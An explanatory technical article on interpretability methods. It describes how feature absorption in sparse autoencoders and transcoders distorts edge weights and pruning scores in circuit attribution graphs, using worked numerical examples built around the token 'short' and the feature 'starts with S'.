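# Double counting and redundant paths in circuits built from logically overlapping features

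## General features, subcase features and the circuits made from them

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces a particular output. Researchers choose a behaviour of a language model, such as naming the first letter of a word, and search for the small set of internal parts that produce it. The circuit is the graph of these parts and the connections between them. In one widely used version, the parts are learned features, which are units that a second network extracts from the model's internal activity. People can usually give each feature a short label, such as "starts with S" or "the word short".

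Some of those labels overlap. The word "short" starts with S, so a circuit for first letters can contain a general node for words starting with S and a subcase node for "short", both contributing to the same answer. These may be two causes or one cause counted twice. Which it is depends largely on how the auxiliary network divided the work between the two nodes, and the usual training method tends to produce a rather awkward division.

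### Dictionaries and latents

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks inside the model) transform each token's vector separately. The vector at any point is called an activation. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore start from the linear representation hypothesis, that the model stores each concept as a direction in the vector space and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap a little.

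A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network for recovering such directions. In the form used by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, an encoder first computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

from the activation x, where E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then computes the reconstruction

x̂ = D·z + c.

Each entry of z belongs to one latent. The latent's row of E determines when it fires, and its column of D, the decoder direction, is what it writes. The reconstruction is therefore a plain sum: every active latent adds its own direction, scaled by how strongly it fires. The whole trained collection of latents is a dictionary. Training minimises

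‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and so keeps most of them at zero on any one token. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reproducing its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this helps. If SAEs sit before and after an MLP layer, the original neurons still lie between them, so the strength of the connection from one latent to another depends on the input. A transcoder replaces the layer, so the connection splits into a fixed weight and the earlier latent's activation on the prompt. Transcoder latents were also about as readable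 as SAE latents. In a blind comparison, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

These dictionaries can be very large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer. In cross-layer transcoders, latents also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

### Feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build circuits out of SAE latents. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, which they keep in the graph as an error node. In their small model, the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. They then take a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number that measures the behaviour, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

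A node's indirect effect is the change in that number when researchers run the model on the first input but set the node to its value on the second. If there is only one input, they set the node to zero instead, which is an ablation. Doing this separately for every latent would take far too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients, keep the nodes whose effects are above a threshold, and filter the edges the same way.

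Circuits built from transcoders describe a replacement model, which is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. An attribution graph represents the replacement model on one prompt, and its edges show each node's direct linear contribution to later nodes.

It is still unclear how well the replacement reproduces the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that transcoders were better at recovering fine-grained concepts, but a pruned set of neurons made a more faithful replacement model. They also found that a substantial fraction of the latents active in late layers closely match single MLP neurons, while the other latents vary more between training runs. A narrow latent like "short" should therefore be treated with some caution, since a second training run might not produce it.

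### A latent and the concept in its label

A concept is a property that a piece of text has or lacks, such as starting with S. A latent is a unit in one particular trained dictionary. People usually label a latent with a concept by reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. This method does not check texts where the concept is present but the latent does not fire, so a label can be wrong there without anybody noticing.

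Labels can also be too narrow. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both the concept and the latent as sets of tokens, so they can count the mismatches. They took 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B and matched each letter of the alphabet to the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of the matches were close. More often, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so its real concept is something like "B near the start".

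The concept "short" (the word) implies the concept "starts with S", because no text can have the first property and lack the second. When the concepts of two latents are related this way, the latent for the implied concept is the general feature and the other is the subcase feature. Papers often call them parent and child. Because the implication holds between concepts, it does not guarantee that the general latent fires whenever the subcase latent does.

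To find such pairs automatically, researchers usually measure the share of the subcase latent's active tokens on which the general latent is also active, and accept the pair if that share passes a threshold. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure activation coverage and shows that it accepts pairs with no shared meaning. For example, one latent fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the test counts a latent for those two words as its subcase. Latents that fire on a large share of all tokens are a bigger problem, because the test accepts them as the general latent for almost any other latent.

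Latents can also fail to nest when the concepts they represent do. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 cases in which one human concept lies inside another, such as "starts with st" inside "starts with s". The matching latents were nested in the same way in 0.8% of cases. In 39%, a single latent represented both concepts, and in 29%, the narrower concept's latent lay partly outside the broader one's. These figures come from isolated tokens and hand-set thresholds, so the exact shares may not hold in other settings, but only a very large correction would support the assumption that latents have the same logical relations as their labels.

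### Four ways to code "short"

Let g be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w its direction for the word "short". The activation contains g + w on the token "short" and g on other S-words, ignoring whatever is specific to those words. A dictionary can reconstruct these activations in several ways. In the table, δ is a number between 0 and 1, and the last column is the sum of the latent activations on "short", where a latent at full strength counts as 1.

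| Coding | General latent on "short" | Subcase latent on "short" | Other S-words | Total activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire cleanly | fires, writes g | fires, writes w | general latent fires | 2 |
| Full absorption | silent | fires, writes g + w | general latent fires | 1 |
| Partial absorption | fires weakly, writes (1 − δ)g | fires, writes w + δg | general latent fires at full strength | 2 − δ |
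| Splitting, no general latent | does not exist | fires, writes g + w | other narrow latents fire, each writing g plus its own detail | 1 |

People who read the labels tend to imagine the clean coding, in which the general latent has no exceptions. Under absorption, the general latent looks like a detector for words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the S direction along with its own. Under partial absorption, the general latent fires only weakly on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the rest of the S direction.

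Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary represent a concept that one latent represented in a smaller dictionary. It can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", both easy to recognise. Such a split can coexist with absorption, because a latent for lowercase "s" is still general relative to "short" and can still fail to fire on it. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where splitting leaves no general latent.

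Full absorption and complete splitting look the same on the token "short", because in both cases one latent fires and writes g + w. They differ only on other S-words, so a reader cannot tell from the graph for a single prompt about "short" which of the two the dictionary contains.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

All four codings can reconstruct the activation perfectly, so only the penalty term in the training loss separates them. Clean coding needs two latents at full strength on "short", while absorption needs one, so absorption has a lower penalty every time the word appears.

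Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They chose four true directions at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Each direction was either absent or present with strength exactly 1, and each training example was the sum of the directions present. The first was present with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. They then trained an SAE with four latents, one for each direction, on 100 million examples with an L1 penalty (the sum of activations in the formula above).

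When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent read one true direction and wrote that same direction. The researchers then made one change, allowing the second direction to occur only with the first, though still in 5% of all examples. This made the first direction the general feature and the second its subcase.

The general latent still wrote exactly the general direction, but its encoder now responded to "general and not subcase", so it did not fire on any example containing the subcase. The subcase latent still fired exactly when the subcase was present, but it now wrote the sum of both directions. The other two latents, whose directions were still independent, were still perfect, which points to the hierarchy, rather than a general weakness in training, as the cause of the damage.

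For both affected latents, what the encoder reads no longer matches what the decoder writes. This asymmetry is typical of absorption and explains why researchers have tried tying the encoder and decoder weights as one remedy.

The same authors also give a proof, and it is short enough to follow in full. Suppose the general latent reads g − δw and writes g, while the subcase latent reads w and writes w + δg. At δ = 0 this is the clean coding and at δ = 1 it is full absorption. On an S-word other than "short" the activation is g, so the general latent fires at 1, the subcase latent at 0, and the output is g. On "short" the activation is g + w. The general latent fires at 1 − δ and the subcase latent at 1, and the output is

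(1 − δ)g + (w + δg) = g + w.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p is the probability that both directions are present and q the probability that the general one is present alone, the average penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q,

which falls steadily as δ rises. So whenever the subcase occurs at all, the loss is lowest at full absorption. With the toy experiment's frequencies, p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, and the cost drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

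The proof only compares dictionaries within one family of weights, indexed by δ. It does not show that training must end up in that family, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiment. The proof also lets the subcase latent's decoder direction grow longer as it takes on more of g. If decoder directions must have length one, the absorbing latent has to fire at √2, about 1.41, to write g + w. This is well below 2, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

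Absorption can occur without an explicit sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a TopK-style SAE on twelve directions, with a general one present 40% of the time and a subcase present in 60% of those examples. The SAE allowed two active latents per example on average, and absorption appeared just as clearly as with a penalty. When so few latents can be active, using one to represent both the general direction and the subcase leaves the other free to represent something else, which improves reconstruction.

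These experiments all used SAEs, while many circuits use transcoders. The penalty works the same way in both, and Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, formalise the connection by writing the two as one optimisation problem with different inputs and targets. They state a theorem that hierarchical concepts give rise to absorption patterns at partial minima of the loss, where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement as long as the same latents fire on the same concepts. The theorem identifies absorption as a place where training can get stuck, which is a somewhat different claim from the proof above that absorption gives a lower loss.

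*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which one general latent replaces the subcase latents altogether. By its calculation, this gives a lower loss than coding k simultaneously active subcases separately once the penalty λ reaches α²k/(k − 1), where α is the size of each subcase's own component. The condition can never hold for "short", because a token is only one word at a time, so k is 1 and the formula gives no finite threshold.

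### Less tidy hierarchies

Real activations vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general direction vary slightly (a variance of 0.1), absorption became partial instead of full. The general latent fired at 1.00 when the general direction occurred alone. When both directions were present at strength 1, it fired at 0.22 and the subcase latent fired at 1.27. When the general direction's strength was 0.90 instead, the general latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire.

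The general latent fires weakly on "short" because an absorbing latent writes the two directions in a fixed proportion. When the true proportion shifts, the general latent fires a little to make up the difference. The two activations still add up to 1.49, less than the 2 that clean coding would require. The general latent's activation on "short" is therefore a correction term, not a measure of how strongly the token "starts with S".

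Partial absorption can also occur without strict implication. In another variant, the subcase occurred with the general direction 95% of the time and by itself the other 5%. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when only the general direction was present. The absorption was milder, presumably because a subcase latent that always wrote the general direction would now sometimes be wrong.

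Weak correlation seems harmless when the dictionary is large enough. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made one direction twice as likely when another was present (20% versus 10%), and an SAE with a latent for each direction recovered both. Problems therefore begin somewhere between a loose association and near-certain co-occurrence, and a pair like "short" and "starts with S" is at the near-certain end.

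The same paper describes a different problem that occurs when the dictionary is too small to give the subcase its own latent. The general latent then takes in part of the subcase's direction, in both the encoder and decoder. The authors call this hedging. It gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, while absorption gets worse as they get wider, so changing the size mostly replaces one problem with the other.

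How far these results carry over to real dictionaries depends partly on how many directions are active at once. The toy examples here have only a few. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that earlier toy studies generally find latents aligned with the true directions in favourable conditions, with absorption and splitting as specific failures under hierarchy. Its own results, with about eight directions active at once, differ from this pattern. The difference may come from the density, the plain L1 training or a stricter standard for what counts as a match. The toy examples are good evidence for why absorption happens but not for how often, although *A is for Absorption* reports it in every language-model SAE tested.

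## How edges divide one effect between overlapping features

Suppose a model has to name the first letter of "short". In a later layer, a latent we can call "say S" fires and promotes S as the answer. In the attribution graph, "say S" may have one incoming edge from the general latent for words starting with S and another from the latent for "short". The sum of the two edge weights is reliable, but how it splits between the edges depends mostly on the dictionary, so the individual weights don't reliably measure the strengths of two causes.

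### What the number on an edge measures

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the weight of the edge from a source s to a target t as

edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the source's activation on the prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's preactivation rises for each unit of that activation. The preactivation is the target's total input before applying the threshold that determines whether it fires.

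In the simplest case, the source and target sit at the same token and are connected only by the residual stream, the token's running vector to which every layer adds its output. Then w is the dot product of the source's decoder direction with the target's encoder row, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived for transcoders. A source can also affect the target through attention heads, so in general w is the sum over all such routes. Ameisen and colleagues make every route linear by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the actual run. They also block any route that passes through another latent, because other edges already account for it.

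An edge is a direct effect as Pearl (2001) defines it in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, meaning the effect that remains when all intermediate variables stay constant. A node's total effect is the effect of changing it and letting everything downstream respond. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, that a feature circuit uses both. A node's weight is its total effect on the output, and an edge's weight is a direct effect on one target.

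The residual stream is a sum, and the target's encoder acts on it linearly. The preactivation must therefore equal the sum of what each part contributes:

h(t) = Σ edge(s→t), over all sources s.

*Circuit Tracing* prints w alone inside this sum, but the activation has to be there too. The sources include token embeddings and error nodes as well as latents. Dunefsky and colleagues say their version requires the graph to include the constant bias terms, and the transcoder error to be zero or have its own node.

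If "say S" has a preactivation of 3, its incoming edges sum to 3, and no part of that 3 is assigned to more than one edge. A complete graph therefore cannot double-count effects on a single target.

This argument applies to any way of writing the residual stream as a sum, whether or not the dictionary is a good one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits on MLP neurons without training a dictionary, and they find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write plus a constant, so one could trace "say S" back to neurons instead, and those edges would also add up to 3. Choosing different units changes how the total is divided but not the total itself, which depends on the model and the chosen target.

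The sum also omits any effect that works by changing attention patterns, because the method holds those patterns fixed. If the "short" latent helps a later token attend back to "short", no edge in the graph includes that contribution.

### Four divisions of the same total

Let g again be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Suppose the encoder of "say S" reads g with weight 2 and w with weight 1. On "short", the earlier layer writes g + w, so it contributes 2 + 1 = 3 to the preactivation, regardless of which dictionary we use to describe it. The codings from the previous section divide the 3 as follows.

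| Coding of "short" | Edge from general latent | Edge from subcase latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire cleanly | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Half absorption (δ = ½) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Full absorption | none | 3 | 3 |
| Splitting, no general latent | none | 3 | 3 |

With half absorption, the general latent fires at ½ and writes ½g, which adds 1 to the target. The subcase latent writes w + ½g, which adds 1 + 1 = 2. When a fraction δ is absorbed, the general latent's edge is 2(1 − δ) and the subcase latent's edge is 1 + 2δ. The edges are equal at δ = ¼, so the subcase latent has the larger edge once absorption is more than a quarter complete.

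The target "say S" has a weight of 2 on a word's first letter and 1 on the particular word. The general latent's activation of 0.22 in Chanin and colleagues' partial absorption experiment implies a δ of about 0.78, which gives edges of 0.44 for the letter and 2.56 for the word. A reader of these edges would wrongly conclude that "say S" responds mainly to the particular word and only slightly to its first letter.

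Ameisen and colleagues describe absorption as specific features that "steal credit" from general ones. For the edges this is exact: the amount that moves is δ times the target's weight on g. It follows that different targets suffer to different degrees:

- A target that reads only w has edges of 0 and 1 in every coding, so absorption makes no difference to it.
- A target that reads only g, with weight 2, gets edges of 2 and 0 from the clean coding. Full absorption gives it a single edge of 2 from "short", a word it is completely insensitive to.
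- A target that reads g with weight 2 and w with weight −1 has a positive and a negative edge under clean coding. Full absorption leaves one edge of +1, and the inhibition disappears from the graph.

The last case seems the most damaging for anyone inferring a mechanism from the graph, because a real suppressing effect has no edge of its own.

This division occurs in real graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", they found three latents active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three had positive edges to the same later nodes. On this prompt, all that mattered about the word was that it starts with D, so the three edges divide what is effectively one contribution. The researchers group such latents into a supernode.

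Shabalin and Piotrowski found an even clearer case in Gemma 3 4B, where two transcoder latents match the same MLP neuron equally well. Two nodes in a graph then represent one neuron of the original model. If each latent writes part of what the neuron writes, the two edges split the neuron's contribution and add up to the right amount, so the neuron isn't counted twice.

Two latents in a graph can represent the same neuron of the original model without their edges counting it twice. If each latent writes part of what the neuron writes, the two edges split the neuron's contribution and add up to the right amount.

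### When both latents write the general direction

The divisions above all assume that the dictionary reconstructs g + w perfectly. Suppose instead that the general latent fires at full strength and writes g, while the subcase latent writes g + w. Together they write 2g + w, but the model wrote only g + w, so the error node, which makes up the difference, is −g.

The edges into "say S" are now 2 from the general latent, 3 from the subcase latent and −2 from the error node. They still add up to the preactivation of 3. But if the reader hides the error node, the visible edges add up to 5, and the general direction really is counted twice.

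Error nodes are easy to leave out of an explanation because they have no incoming edges or label to describe. Ameisen and colleagues note that the circuits they highlight usually include only some of the non-error nodes.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Training penalises reconstruction error, so a dictionary that wrote g twice on every "short" would increase both terms of the loss. A milder version is more plausible, in which the general latent fires fully and the subcase latent writes w + 0.3g. The edges are then 2, 1.6 and −0.6. The largest cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on a small 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which leaves room for errors of this size. Those figures cover errors of every kind, and nobody has measured how much comes from overlapping latents.

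A small error edge doesn't rule out a double count either, because the error node combines everything the dictionary got wrong at that layer and token. Suppose the dictionary also misses an unrelated direction that contributes +2 to "say S". The true preactivation is then 5, and the error edge is −2 + 2 = 0. The two visible edges add up to exactly 5, even though the graph still counts g twice.

### Edges from "short" to a later "starts with S"

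So far both latents have been sources for the same target, but the graph can also contain an edge from a "short" latent in an early layer to a "starts with S" latent in a later one. A reader would naturally take this edge to mean that the model first identifies the word and then computes its first letter.

That may be right, but two different situations produce the same edge. In one, the early latent writes only w, and the later latent reads w and writes g, so the later layer has computed the first letter from the word. In the other, the early latent has absorbed the general direction and writes g + w, while the later latent reads g and ignores w. The first letter was already present in the early layer, and the edge only shows it being carried forward. Both edges have a weight of 1, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to check which part of the early latent's decoder direction the later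 encoder reads, for instance by estimating g from other S-words.

The type of dictionary also affects the edges. An SAE on the residual stream represents whatever is present at its layer, so a direction that passes through several layers unchanged gets a new latent in each layer's dictionary, and large but uninformative edges connect these latents. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that residual stream vectors at adjacent layers are more similar in larger models. It also notes that matching latents between separately trained SAEs is not straightforward, which complicates circuit analysis.

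A transcoder latent describes something that an MLP adds, so a direction that is merely present in the residual stream does not create a node. But the MLP may add more of what is already there. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. They suggest that such chains arise because the residual stream in many models grows in size from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information to stop new information from drowning it out. The model does perform this amplification, but the seven nodes are not separate steps of reasoning. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the whole chain into latents in layer 1, though the resulting causal structure differs from the original model's.

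In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) try to sort carried directions from new ones automatically. For each latent from the SAE at a layer's output, they look for the most similar decoder direction at the layer's input, its MLP output and its attention output. If only the input contains a close match, they classify the latent as translated, meaning carried over. If the input and one of the modules both match, the layer has probably processed the latent. If only a module matches, they classify it as newborn. In Gemma 2 2B, they found fewer new latents after layer 18, where most latents propagated from earlier layers.

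*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) suggests nearly the opposite. More than half of the latents appear and disappear at each layer, a share that rises to 80% in later layers. Much of the gap may come from the paper's criterion, which counts a latent as passed through only if its activations correlate at 0.95 or more with those of a latent in the next layer. Absorption alone would lower that correlation. If one layer's general latent is off on "short" and the next layer's is on, their activations differ even though the model carried g forward unchanged.

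Similarity between directions is an indirect test. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) use a more direct one in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They encode the layer's output with the SAE, subtract the MLP's contribution, encode the result, and compare the two encodings. If a latent's activation is the same in both, the MLP did not change it. Applied to "starts with S", this would show whether the later layer's MLP contributed to the latent, but not what the attention heads did.

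They then looked for triples in which an existing latent and an MLP latent together predict a later latent, and checked them by ablating the MLP latent. In Pythia-160M, ablation changed the later latent by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88% of these, neither earlier latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one, so low similarity is poor evidence that the MLP did nothing. High similarity between the MLP latent and the later latent was fairly good evidence of a strong effect, since 70% of such triples had one. In Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, the 0.7 threshold missed only 54% of the strong triples, so the size of the problem probably varies a good deal between models.

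Suppressing "short" and checking whether the later latent weakens can't distinguish the two situations, because the latent would weaken in both. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, such experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm direct edges, since they measure the same linear overlap between decoder and encoder that produced the edge. Interventions can instead test the effects further downstream.

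### What "spurious" can mean

People might call any of these edges spurious, but the word covers three different faults, which need different repairs.

An edge in the replacement model may represent a connection that the original model does not use. Interference is one cause. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so one latent's decoder direction can overlap with another's encoder row by accident. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 latents against about 150 million tokens and found that even among the most extreme positive weights, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together. Such a weight does no harm on a single prompt, because an edge from an inactive latent is zero, but it can look like an important connection in a graph built from weights alone. The researchers therefore reweight connections by how often the two latents fire together.

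That filter cannot catch a mislabelled edge, such as the edge from an absorbing "short" latent to a target that reads only g. The two latents fire together, the edge's value is correct, and removing the source's contribution changes the target. Only the label is wrong, because it attributes to the word an effect that belongs to its first letter. Deleting the edge would remove a real effect from the explanation, so the fix is a better label or a dictionary that keeps g out of the "short" latent.

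An edge may also duplicate an amount that another edge already contains. For example, edges of 2 and 3 add up to 5, but if a hidden error edge contributes −2, the model wrote only 3. Similar labels on two latents are not enough to show duplication, because the latents may be splitting one effect between them. One has to check whether their contributions add up to more than the model wrote.

### Edges from gradients and the path through the middle

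Duplicates arise most easily when a method computes an edge without blocking the routes through other nodes. Marks and colleagues faced this problem in their sparse feature circuits, which predate *Circuit Tracing*. They placed SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and estimated edges from gradients.

Let A be a latent in the residual stream of one layer, C a latent in the residual stream of the next, and B a latent at the output of the MLP between them. The ordinary gradient of C with respect to A includes everything that A does to C, including what it does by changing B. But the graph already has edges from A to B and from B to C. The appendix to the paper therefore subtracts the mediated part. Writing y for the measured behaviour and ΔA for the change in A between the two inputs, the score is

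score(A→C) = ∂y/∂C · (∂C/∂A − Σ ∂C/∂B · ∂B/∂A) · ΔA,

where the sum runs over all intermediate nodes B.

Suppose A is "short", B is the general latent and C is "say S". One unit of A raises C by 2 directly. It also raises B by 1, and that increase in B raises C by 3, so the full gradient is 5. With the correction, the direct edge is worth 2 and the path through B is worth 3, which add up to 5. Without it, the direct edge is worth 5 and the path is still worth 3, so the graph appears to account for an effect of 8. The uncorrected graph also makes "short" seem to act mostly on its own, when three fifths of its effect goes through the general latent.

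The correction needs care when the intermediate nodes affect one another. In the Pythia models that Marks and colleagues studied, attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so neither affects the other. In GPT-2, the MLP comes after attention, so the earlier residual stream (A) can affect the next residual stream (D) by four routes: directly, through attention (B), through the MLP (C), or through B and then C.

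Suppose every direct link has strength 1. Each route then contributes 1, and the full gradient from A to D is 4. Subtracting the products of the full gradients through B (1 × 2) and through C (2 × 1) leaves 0, which wrongly implies that A has no direct effect on D. The direct effect is 1, but the route through both B and C is included in each product, so it is subtracted twice. Using only the direct link for the last step of each product gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and subtracting 3 from 4 gives the correct direct effect of 1.

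Transcoder graphs avoid the subtraction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the software detaches each latent's activation so that no gradient can flow through it. A backward pass from a target then yields only the direct edges into that target. Hanna and colleagues call these edge weights exact, and describe the earlier gradient-based ones as faster than ablation but lower in quality. The weights are exact for the replacement model with its attention frozen, but not necessarily for the original model. To prevent double counting, Dunefsky and colleagues instead traced separate paths back from the target and merged them, giving each edge the sum over the distinct paths that begin with it.

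Double counting can also occur in an intervention. A cross-layer latent in layer 1 may write to both layer 2 and layer 3. If a researcher adds its contribution at both layers while the model runs, the change at layer 2 may also alter what layer 3 computes, so layer 3 receives the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them at those values.

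Correcting for mediated paths does not guarantee a useful explanation. A replication of the sparse feature circuit method on GPT-2 small included this correction and still had a negative result. An initial check on the prompt "Copyright (C", using only residual stream SAEs, did recover a latent for words beginning with C, which earlier work had seen persist across layers. The replicators then used SAEs from all sublayers on five prompts and looked at the most important latent just before each output. That latent seemed to predict the model's top next token in only two of the five. For those two, they followed the strongest edges back and found mostly latents with no clear meaning, along with one for casual exclamations that appeared in both graphs.

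The replication used five prompts, one small model and one person's reading of the labels, so it is weak evidence against the method in general. Marks and colleagues used the same method to find readable circuits for subject-verb agreement. Whether one of the three misses counts as a failure also depends on how specific an explanation has to be, which is partly a matter of taste. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the model's top prediction was "Jordan". The most important latent promoted various surnames that follow "Michael", but the replicators wanted a more specific feature.

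## How pruning scores count overlapping paths

The edges into a node are certain to add up only in a complete attribution graph, but complete graphs are too large to read. Around a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph before reading it, scoring each node by how much it contributes to the answer. The score works fairly well for one latent at a time. When two latents overlap, it can overstate or understate the pair's importance, depending on how the edges connect them.

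### From edge weights to influence

Ameisen and colleagues start from a matrix A of edge weights, with a row for each target node and a column for each source. They replace each weight with its absolute value and divide every row by its sum, so each target's inputs add up to 1. Each entry of A is then the source's share of the target's input, ignoring sign.

A source can also act through other nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² contains the total strength of all two-edge paths, A³ that of all three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

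B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward. A node's influence score is its entry in the answer token's row of B. If the graph includes several possible answers, the score is an average over their rows, weighted by each answer's probability.

A node's influence score is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the answer passes through it. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share, and it stops when it reaches a token embedding or an error node. For example, if "say S" is the only input to the answer S, and itself receives 2 from the general latent and 1 from "short", then "say S" scores 1, the general latent 2/3 and "short" 1/3.

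The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then recomputes the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence. For an edge into an answer, it uses the answer's probability instead of the target's influence. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total edge score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

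Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they correspond only "very roughly" to percentages of influence on the answer. One reason is that the total is a sum over nodes, and several nodes can lie on the same path.

### Overlapping latents on one path

Suppose an early "short" latent is the only input to a later general latent, which is the only input to "say S". Every share is 1, so "short" and the general latent both score 1. Their scores add up to 2 in this chain, compared with 1 when the two latents fed "say S" in parallel.

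Each score is correct on its own, because removing either latent breaks the path. The same is true in the mixed case from the previous section, where "short" adds 2 to a target directly and 3 through the general latent. The general latent scores 0.6, and removing it would eliminate three fifths of the effect. "Short" scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and removing it would eliminate the whole effect. But the scores add up to 1.6, because both include the path through the general latent.

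This matters because the 80% cut is based on a sum of scores. Take a path like the seven Copenhagen latents that Ameisen and colleagues found with per-layer transcoders, and suppose it carries 60% of the influence on the answer. Four unrelated latents carry 10% each. (I leave out the token embeddings to keep the arithmetic short.)

If one latent represented the whole path, the total would be 1, and the cut would keep that latent and two of the four others. With seven latents in a row, the total is 7 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.6. Six of the chain's latents make up 78% of that total, so the cut keeps those six and removes all four latents outside the chain.

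Cross-layer transcoders reduce the problem by merging such chains. On a capital-analogy prompt, the average path from token to answer was 2.3 edges long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

One can score a pair or larger group by the probability that the backward walk passes through at least one member. The chain of "short" and the general latent then scores 1 rather than 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a measure of this kind for latents that represent a word the model is about to write, such as "accountant". It reports the proportion of the flow from inputs to answer that passes through the group.

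### Latents that correct each other

Suppose a target receives +3 from the general latent, −2 from "short" and +1 from an unrelated latent. Its preactivation is 2. The absolute values add up to 6, so the latents get 50%, 33% and 17% of the influence. The overlapping pair gets 83% in total, although its net contribution is +1, the same as the unrelated latent's.

The individual shares are defensible because removing each of the three latents alone would change the preactivation by 3, 2 and 1, the same ratio as their shares. The shares are misleading only about the pair, since removing both of its latents changes the preactivation by 1.

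Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. The shares then become 75%, 0% and 25%. The pair still gets too much, and "short" gets no influence through this target, so pruning may delete the latent that makes the correction. Keeping the signs and dividing by the true sum would give the pair its correct 50%, but the shares become extremely large when the inputs nearly cancel. For example, inputs of +3, −3 and +0.1 would get shares of 3,000%, −3,000% and 100%.

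How much the score inflates the pair also depends on the dictionary. The edges are +3 and −2 when the coding is clean and the target reads the general direction g with weight 3 and the word direction w with weight −2. If "short" has fully absorbed g, the target receives a single edge of +1, and the overlapping latents' share falls from 83% to 50%. The score is fairer here with absorption, but the single edge hides the inhibition from w.

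Error nodes can gain influence in the same way. In the earlier example of real double counting, the general latent contributed 2, "short" 3 and the error node −2. The error node's share of the total absolute contribution is 2/7, or 29%. A reader might conclude that the dictionary missed an important input to "say S", when the error node is only removing a surplus that the dictionary created.

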